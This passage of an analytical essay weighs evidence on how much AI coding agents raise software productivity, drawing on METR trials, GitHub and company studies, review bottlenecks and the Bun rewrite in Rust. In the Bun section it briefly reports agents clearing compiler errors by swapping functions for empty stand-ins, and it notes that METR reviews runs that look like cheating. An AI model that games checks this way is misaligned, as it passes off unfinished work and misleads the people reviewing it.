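The formula is optimistic because agents interfere with each other. If any two changes to the same code have a 1% chance of conflicting, ten simultaneous changes contain 45 pairs and produce about one conflict every two rounds. A hundred changes contain 4,950 pairs and produce about 50 conflicts per round. Ten times as many agents would create 110 times as many conflicts, unless somebody divides the work so that they rarely touch the same files. Cursor's first attempt had a similar problem. Agents waited for a shared file, and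 20 of them accomplished about as much as two or three.

Human review can also limit output. A programmer who spends 15 minutes reviewing each change can review 32 in an eight-hour day. If an agent finishes a change every half hour, two agents produce that many in the same time, and a third only adds to the backlog of unreviewed changes. Automatic tests and reviewing agents can take over some of the checking, but they miss some mistakes.

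Each of METR's evaluations consists of about 1,000 separate runs, which together should take about a day. An evaluation actually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review the runs that look like cheating.

An agent can also make model calls in parallel to improve its plans rather than to save time. At every step, GTA1 asked a model for four plans at once and used another call to pick the best. On one task that both agents completed, GTA1 took almost twice as long as Agent S2.

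### What the work costs

Running ten agents for an hour costs about ten times as much as running one. If the work divides perfectly, ten agents finish it sooner than one would, at the same total cost. Usually the total cost is higher, because each agent has to read the instructions and much of the same code before it can start.

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but used a third as many tokens on Artificial Analysis' coding benchmarks, so the cost per task was about the same.

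The cost of a long run depends heavily on the price of cached input, the part of the prompt that the model processed in an earlier call. A 100-step run that adds 1,000 tokens per step uses five million input tokens, which would cost $50 at GPT-6 Astra's full price of $10 per million. Caching lowers the price of nearly all of them to $1 per million and the total to about $6. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra charges $8 per million for new input and $0.40 for cached input, so the same run would cost about $3, not counting the output.

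A buyer also pays for failed attempts. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each completed task. The table does this for OSWorld 2.0, including StateAct, the harness that Yang and colleagues built to work through files and code before using the screen:

| Set-up | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, reference harness | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
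| GPT-5.5, reference harness | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference harness | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in StateAct | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 |

At $50 an hour, a person would cost about $80 for a task of median length. The table's three agents in the reference harness cost more than that, and StateAct cost less. In the same harness, MiniMax M3 cost only about $52 per completed task, but it completed just 4.6% of the tasks. The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because they mostly complete the shorter tasks and someone has to check which results are correct. However, it uses models from the first half of 2026, and costs have fallen quickly since then. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, matches Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task.

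## What faster code writing does to the output of people and firms

Faster and cheaper coding matters to a company only if it leads to more or better software. Researchers have looked for effects on the time per task, the number of lines and commits, pull requests, releases of finished software, and how much people use that software.

Each of these measures can improve without the next one improving. A developer may finish her tasks sooner but spend the saved hours on extras that nobody needs. She may produce more lines because the agent writes wordier code, or open more pull requests that then sit unreviewed. Her team may merge more changes without releasing new versions more often, and a company may release twice as many apps without getting more installs.

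### The trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The main tool was Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster.

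According to a news story reposted on SoylentNews, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have expected to need 91 minutes, believed afterwards that they had needed 96, and actually needed 143.

The trial is now dated because it tested the tools of February to June 2025. Its participants also already knew their code, which left an assistant less to contribute, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

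*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of the 4,867 developers received an autocomplete tool. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The results don't contradict METR's, because the people, tools and measure were all different.

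### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

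The new intervals both include zero, but METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. Over all ten, it would save almost 30%. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she dreads having to do them without AI, the measured saving will be only 10%.

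Timing the tasks had also become harder. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many minutes to assign to each task. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering other designs, such as shorter trials with higher pay, or tasks that the participants can't choose. Any design that requires people to work without AI will become more expensive as they get used to having it.

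### Seven people's transcripts

An alternative is to study records of agents' work. A researcher at METR took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The researcher used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the work. The researcher then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message.

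The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two main agents, while the others mostly ran one at a time. The researcher treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain.

The judge's time estimates were probably too long. In most of 34 test cases, they were longer than the ones people gave, and they were typically off by a factor of two to three. They were also based on a generic engineer, whereas the staff mostly did work they specialised in and would have been quicker.

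People also use agents for work they would otherwise have left undone. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests. If that work had no value, a tenfold time saving would shrink to 5.3-fold. It presumably had some value, but less than the estimated time suggests.

Finally, the ratio covers only the work people did with Claude Code. Someone who codes with an agent for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times the normal amount.

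Even with these problems, the study suggests a substantial gain on the tasks people choose to give to agents. Several of the staff made their own estimates, and all were lower than the judge's. This is a small exception to the pattern of the 2025 trial, in which developers thought AI had saved them time when it hadn't.

### Lines and commits

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of what developers produce. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares autocomplete with "sync" agents, which work under a developer's supervision, and "async" agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

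The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, which would have contaminated a comparison group from the same year. They then measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three combined |
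|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The async column shows only the agent's own output, as a percentage of what the developer used to produce. The last column is the sum of the other columns, so the 17.3 combines autocomplete users from 2022 with agent users from 2025, and no single group of developers increased its output by that much.

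Somebody about to start a big project may install a new tool for it, which could make the tool seem to increase output more than it does. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits barely changed in the long run after people subscribed to GitHub Pro and rose 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23% is best read as a rough upper limit on the bias. It is far below the 109% for sync agents, though not far below the effect of autocomplete. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect also jumped after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which is consistent with better models increasing output and hard to explain by the timing of people's projects.

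The percentages are averages over developers, and the least active developers gained most. Those who made 0.4 commits a week before adopting an agent increased their commits by 217%, compared with 62% for those who made about 21 a week. Weighting the four activity groups by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits. This figure is probably more useful to an employer, whose developers mostly resemble the active group.

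Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because agents often write more verbose code than people. An agent may use 300 lines for a feature that a careful programmer could write in 100.

Inside companies, the increase is much smaller. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees, using records from 2021 to March 2026. Lines of code rose by an average of 30% after a company introduced agents, and commits by 20%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. A company's total includes people who rarely use an agent, while the GitHub study follows individuals who chose to adopt one. Company work also differs from public projects, many of which are hobbies.

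### Pull requests and the wait for review

Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they identified when each company adopted AI assistants or agents, then compared the change before and after adoption with the change over the same period at companies that adopted at other times. This removes constant differences between companies and trends that affect them all, but not the effects of other changes at a company around the time of adoption. For example, a new head of engineering might have brought in agents and also reorganised the teams.

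Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that companies opened 23% more pull requests after agents arrived, but the average time from opening to merging one grew by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request and asked for changes almost twice as often. The share of employees who took part in reviews rose by 14%.

In a steady state, the number of open pull requests equals the number that arrive per day times the days each one stays open. If arrivals grow by 23% and the time each stays open grows by 49%, the number open at any moment grows by 83% (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). Each open pull request can conflict with the others, and its author may have half forgotten it by the time someone reviews it.

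In *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a senior engineer interviewed for the study explained that a process has only one bottleneck at a time, so speeding up coding moves it somewhere else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a company with a "2x mandate" for AI coding tools, and its title suggests that the bottleneck is human review.

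By March 2026, 80% of the companies in the Harvard study also used AI for some code reviews. Agents wrote only 23.3% of review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing.

LinearB, another company that sells tools for measuring developers, found a similar problem in 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' pull requests were merged.

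An agent's pull request may wait because nobody feels responsible for it, or simply because it is bigger. Large changes made with AI were 2.6 times the size of large changes made without it.

LinearB also found that developers who used AI on at least three quarters of their coding days merged 96% more changes per week than a year earlier, while those who didn't use AI merged slightly fewer. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and keen developers may both write more code and use more AI. But merged changes have passed a review, so the rise can't consist entirely of abandoned drafts.

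The evidence is mixed on whether the extra review is needed because agents write bad code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five agents with those by people in popular open-source projects. The agents' code showed signs of security problems no more often than the human code and needed no more follow-up work per line. This may be because people gave the agents small, clearly specified tasks.

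Averages over all agents also hide large differences between them. The odds that a project would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent's code as for human code, and 1.31 times as high for the worst agent's. Claude Code's pull requests had more problems and waited longer for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the others, so the size of the jobs people gave it may partly explain these results.

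### From merged code to released software

In the GitHub study, developers made 2.8 times as many commits but 30% more releases. The 30% is uncertain, partly because the estimates varied by tool. Claude Code users released 29% more, but the estimates for GitHub's own sync agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues also had to leave out anyone who hadn't released anything in the weeks before adopting a tool. This excludes people who published their first program thanks to an agent, so the estimate could be too low.

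Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how fast companies completed the tasks and larger features in their planning software. The tasks hadn't become bigger or more complex either, so that wasn't hiding a real gain. This doesn't prove that the effect is zero, since a gain of a few percent could easily go unnoticed. The data also stop in March 2026, before the strongest current models, and many companies were still learning to use agents.

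Why does so much of the gain disappear? Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

g = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A 1% increase in the input a stage receives from the previous stage raises its output by θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human effort. If σ is high, a large amount of code can replace careful review, while if σ is near zero, the stage requires the two in fixed proportions.

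The economists estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21% and the following stage's output by 9%. Unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%, because the people there would have no more time than before.

The model overstates the problem in one respect, because people can move from writing code to reviewing it, as some did at the companies in the Harvard study. Under the model, a tool that helps a little near the end of the chain may be worth more than one that helps a lot at the beginning, because its gain passes through fewer stages. A good reviewing agent could therefore be more valuable than an even faster coding agent.

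### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new programs released to the public on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since the middle of 2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores and mildly on Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge.

Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch, which the economists estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't increase in any of the four stores. The share of new apps without even a modest audience went up.

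Many of the additional apps may not be very good, or they may be fine but people have limited time to discover and try new software. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for themselves. If the shop with the monthly report gets an agent to build a better one, the owner may save hours every month, but that gain won't appear in app store data.

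### Eight times as much code

Companies such as Google and Anthropic announce the share of their new code that AI writes, but that share doesn't measure productivity. If agents replace every line that people would have typed, the share is 100% and the amount of software is unchanged. If people write as much as before and agents add to it, a share s means total output is 1/(1 − s) times as large, so 50% would mean twice as much code and 90% ten times as much. An outsider can't tell from the share alone which of these has happened, and companies can also choose whether to count autocomplete or lines that a person later rewrote.

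Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for the total output of an Anthropic researcher, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

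The argument depends on how well coding can replace a researcher's other work. Suppose she used to spend half her time on other work, such as choosing experiments and reading results, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work. Then instant coding could at most double her code output, unless some of the code goes to waste. An eightfold increase suggests either that code can partly replace the other work, or that much of the new code matters less than the old.

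The second possibility is quite plausible. In a reply to Kwa, one commenter wrote that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. The GitHub data are another reason for caution. On the combined estimate, lines of code there increased far more than eightfold, while releases rose by 30%. Anthropic's researchers aren't typical GitHub users, but it seems doubtful in both cases that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

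### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR came closer to measuring a company's final output when it studied how fast Anthropic's models improve. Its researchers had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to extracts quoted on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, they interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores of unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and spending on agents.

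METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's internal capability index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

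The index covers only tasks that are easy to check. It may also make the recent pace look more impressive than it is, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes simply add together, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and much less by working on its own.

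#### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures for themselves. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

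METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The 2025 trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

It also isn't clear what the employees meant by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim would be fully true if Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely and have each of its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post's author thinks even a fourfold gain in this sense is very unlikely. Most people who answer a quick poll are probably thinking of the tasks they do with AI.

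Still, the figures of 12 and two don't strictly contradict each other. Research may have diminishing returns, so that progressing twice as fast takes much more than twice the effort. Experiments also need computing power, and a researcher who can write one in five minutes may have to wait days for the result.

#### Redactions and other explanations

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove anything it wanted from the roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions match his own.

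The redactions matter most for judging Imas and Garicano's objection that much of the acceleration comes from greater inputs. A company that hires more researchers and pays for more experiments should make faster progress even without help from AI.

METR answers part of this objection. It is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But staff, data and computing power for experiments are also inputs that cost money, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

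The two explanations also overlap, because Anthropic's spending on running its own agents is an input too. If agents do twice as much research because the company runs twice as many of them, it is reasonable for METR to credit AI and for an economist to credit the budget. Separating the two explanations would require comparing progress with Anthropic's total research spending in each period. METR saw at least some of those figures, but the public can't see them.

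## The claim of a hundredfold advantage in coding

*‘Get 100X the Work Done’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his employees to try AI before asking for more staff. In the fuller extract in Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as baseline expectation* (2025), Lütke says he had seen colleagues take on tasks that Shopify wouldn't have attempted before and use AI "to get 100X the work done". He gave no measurements. That July, 20VC's podcast page *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen* (2025) listed "100x Engineers Are Real" among the interview's topics.

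By November 2026 the phrase was common enough to annoy people. Jan (2026), in *100x Developers*, points out that someone working at 100 times the normal pace would do 300 days' work in three days, which is more than the roughly 260 working days in a year.

No controlled study appears to have measured a gain anywhere near a hundredfold. Results from the experiments in the previous section range from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to developers completing 26% more tasks. Less formal estimates are higher. Willison told Michigan Public (2025) that experienced programmers could become two to five times as productive on certain tasks, and sometimes more. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the highest time savings ratio for any of the seven staff members was about 13, which is probably too high. These figures all predate the strongest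 current models, but those models would have to be many times more useful to justify the claim.

The argument behind the claim goes roughly like this:

1. Agents write code a hundred times as fast as people.
2. The code is as good as the code people write.
3. Writing code is the work of software development.
4. So agents are a hundred times as efficient as people at developing software.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "efficient" means output per unit of time. It could also mean output per hour of human attention or per dollar, and these measures can give very different answers. The claim about speed is partly right, since a model can produce text about a hundred times as fast as a person types, but that comparison leaves out reasoning, testing and waiting. People who make the claim usually cite examples of finished work rather than typing speed.

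### Where the big numbers come from

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, makes an even larger claim. In *gstack*, the page for his coding toolkit, Tan (2026) says he now produces code about 810 times as fast as in 2013, at 11,417 lines a day compared with 14. He counts logical lines, roughly individual statements, because AI inflates the raw line count.

But a programmer can type 14 lines in a few minutes, so something other than typing speed must have kept the 2013 figure low. Other measures of Tan's work give much smaller ratios. In an earlier version of the page, Tan reported 1,237 GitHub contributions (commits, pull requests and similar activity) in early 2026 and 772 in all of 2013. If the 2026 count covers three months, he was contributing about six times as often. On the same page, he compared one person's output now with that of "a team of twenty".

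Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, wrote in January 2026 that Claude Code had generated in an hour what her team had built over the previous year. That would be a ratio of more than 2,000 even if the team had only one member. According to SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem*, the team was building a system for coordinating agents, and not everyone agreed on which of several possible designs to use. Dogan could describe to Claude Code a problem that her colleagues had already spent a year working through. She said the result wasn't perfect and that she was still improving it, so it was presumably closer to a prototype than to a system Google could put into service.

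Salesforce, a business software company, says agents helped it move 33 API endpoints (addresses through which programs exchange data) to a new system in 13 days. It had estimated that the traditional approach would take 231 person-days. Dividing 231 by 13 gives about 18, but nobody tested the estimate by doing the migration the traditional way, and The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* doesn't give the size of the team. If three people worked for 13 days, they used 39 person-days, and the ratio falls to about six.

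The company-wide gains are much smaller. Salesforce reports that it merged 79% more pull requests per developer in April 2026 than a year earlier and completed 51% more work items per developer. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, says engineering productivity rose by more than 30% overall, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). The migration suited agents unusually well because it involved rewriting many similar pieces of code, and engineers had prepared rules and finished examples for them to follow. Outsiders can't verify any of these figures.

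The 52-fold speed-up Anthropic has reported measures how much faster a program ran after a model optimized it. The ratio would be the same whether the model needed ten minutes or ten days to find the improvements.

Other large figures only count agents. Angelo (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future* that Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said he hoped to have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents in ten years. That would be 100 agents per employee. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, already oversees between a few hundred and tens of thousands of agents at a time, according to *The Man Behind Anthropic’s Claude Code Hasn’t Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026). This does not show that he does the work of tens of thousands of programmers, because one agent may build a whole feature while another only checks a file, and a harness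 can start as many agents as its owner will pay for.

Jan thinks a hundredfold gain is possible in a few cases. A complete beginner might take years to learn enough to build and publish a full website alone, but only a few days with AI. This compares a beginner with and without AI, not an agent with a programmer. Jan's examples of small tasks, such as finding out why a test fails only sometimes, would take a person almost three hours and AI ten minutes, a ratio of about 18. He also mentions a tool that takes ten minutes to make and saves every engineer in a company ten minutes a day. In a company with 100 engineers, the tool would save 100 times as much time on the first day as it took to make. That ratio measures the value of the tool, and would be the same if somebody had written it by hand in ten minutes.

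### Moving Bun to Rust

The best evidence for a hundredfold gain is a project that produced a working translation of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created Bun in the programming language Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most mistakes of this kind, so Sumner wanted to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, excluding comments, into Rust.

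*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner completed the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, using Claude Code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source, but he gives much more detail than most people who make such claims.

He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

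The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the project began to interfere with each other's unfinished changes. Sumner banned the Git commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each. The translated code didn't compile at first. After Sumner reorganised it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. When the agents ran the full tests on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later the number had fallen to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

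#### Ninety-seven times as fast, or one and a half?

The port covered about 48,700 lines of Zig per day. How impressive this is depends on how quickly a person could have done the same work, which nobody measured. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. At 260 working days each, that is 780 person-days, or 687 lines per person per day. The table uses this estimate and two assumed rates:

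| Human pace | Ratio to one person | Divided by 50 workflows | Divided by 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines a day | 487 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| 500 lines a day | 97 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 687 lines a day (Sumner's estimate) | 71 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A workflow here is a scripted loop that gives tasks to several agents. Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days, but at most four ran at once, each with 16 agents. Dividing by 64 agents therefore gives a better idea of what one agent achieved.

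In 11 days, one engineer supervising this system did work that he estimates would otherwise have taken 71 times as much human labour. At an assumed 500 lines a day, the hundredfold claim is almost exactly right for this project. But a single agent was only one to eight times as productive per day as a person, even though it also worked at night.

If all 64 agents ran for the full 11 days, they used about 16,900 agent-hours, compared with Sumner's estimate of 6,240 hours of human work. Each agent would then have done about a third as much per hour as an engineer. Their actual hourly output was probably somewhat higher, because 64 was the peak number of agents and the commit log has several gaps. Even so, most of the speed came from running many agents in parallel around the clock.

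The token counts also show that agents can write text much faster than they produce finished software. The agents generated 690 million output tokens, or about 11 per second for each of 64 agents, well below the speed at which the leading models write. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, including comments, so the agents wrote about 680 tokens for every added line. Assuming roughly ten tokens per line of code, less than 2% of their output ended up in the finished change. The rest included reasoning, reviews, commands and code that they later replaced.

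#### What the port cost

At API prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original program. The agents' advantage over human engineers was much smaller in money than in time. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that $165,000 is about a year's base salary for one software engineer at a mid-tier American company. Three such engineers would cost about $495,000 a year, so the agents cost a third as much. This comparison leaves out benefits and other employment costs, which would widen the gap, and Sumner's own time, which would narrow it.

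Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Gergely quotes, calls the price "an incredible deal" because no engineer on that salary could have done the same work in 11 days. This is a good argument if a company is in a hurry. A company that can wait a year would still save money, but far less than 99%.

#### Why it worked

The Zig code specified Bun's behaviour in complete detail, so the agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same structure. Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, which made more than a million checks in each full run. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too.

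Sumner was the right person to supervise the port, because he had created Bun, which he started by translating another program into Zig by hand. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting the instructions when something went wrong. Gergely argues that repeating this requires an engineer who knows the code very well, very good tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the process will work.

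Few projects have all of these. A new product, unlike Bun or the programs in MirrorCode, has no earlier version to copy.

### Is the code as good?

On 8 July, about eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team had fixed all 19, but users may have found more since.

Most of the mistakes came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program updated a list inside a check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the update disappeared too, and a feature that reloads web pages during development sometimes broke. The developers' test version kept the check and worked. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to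 about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The code had passed more than a million checks despite both mistakes.

Still, the new version seems to be at least as good as the old one overall. It fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release, runs 2–5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks, and no longer leaks several megabytes of memory every time a program calls one of Bun's main functions. Sumner says Claude Code has used it since 17 June and that barely anyone noticed. In July, Willison found a Bun version number newer than the latest full release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the new version.

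The 11 days don't include the work that followed. The team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous random testing, which led to about 15 more fixes. The project took 45 days from the start of the port to Claude Code's adoption of the new version, about an eighth of the year Sumner estimated for people. His estimate might also leave out some of this later work, so a fair estimate of the speedup would be somewhere between eightfold and the 33-fold figure based on 11 days.

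The evidence is worse for less carefully supervised code. After Tan boasted of producing 37,000 lines a day, a developer examined one of his websites and found inefficient code, bloat and beginners' mistakes, according to QOSHE's *Y Combinator’s CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026). The Decoder reports that even Karpathy, who is enthusiastic about coding agents, has described their code as bloated, with awkward structures and a lot of copying.

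Poor quality alone can't explain why the measured gains are so far below a hundredfold, though. Suppose a third of an agent's code is padding and reviewers reject half of the rest, close to the share that maintainers rejected in METR's study. An agent that writes a hundred times as fast would still produce 33 times as much acceptable code. The part of the job that isn't coding is a bigger problem for the claim.

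### How much of the job is coding?

Suppose a job used to take one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor s. That share now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole job gets done

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. This formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The earlier formula for dividing a project among n agents is the same law with n in place of s.

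Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of software development. At 30%, a programmer with a 40-hour week codes for 12 hours and spends the other 28 on things like meetings, design, testing and review. If coding becomes a hundred times as fast, the 12 hours shrink to seven minutes, but the other 28 hours remain. The programmer finishes the week's work 1 / (0.7 + 0.003) = 1.42 times as fast.

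The table shows how the result depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up:

| Share of the work accelerated | Gain if that share is 100 times as fast | Gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

A hundredfold gain therefore requires AI to speed up at least 99% of the work. If AI is only a hundred times as fast as the programmer, it has to do all of the work. The programmer with the 40-hour week would have to finish everything, including the meetings, in 24 minutes.

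For a typical programmer, it makes little difference whether coding becomes ten times or a hundred times as fast. When coding takes up 30% of the job, a tenfold speedup makes the whole job 1.37 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup makes it 1.42 times as fast. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". If so, even faster coding would do little for her team.

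The law treats the job as fixed, with each part taking as long as before unless AI speeds it up. In practice, the other parts can get slower, as code review did in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton's Harvard study of software companies.

### Failed attempts and review

Even within coding, the time an agent spends working is only part of the time it takes to get a correct result. Suppose a task takes a person 120 minutes. An agent makes an attempt in six minutes, one-twentieth of the time, but a person has to spend 20 minutes reviewing each attempt, and only half of the attempts are right.

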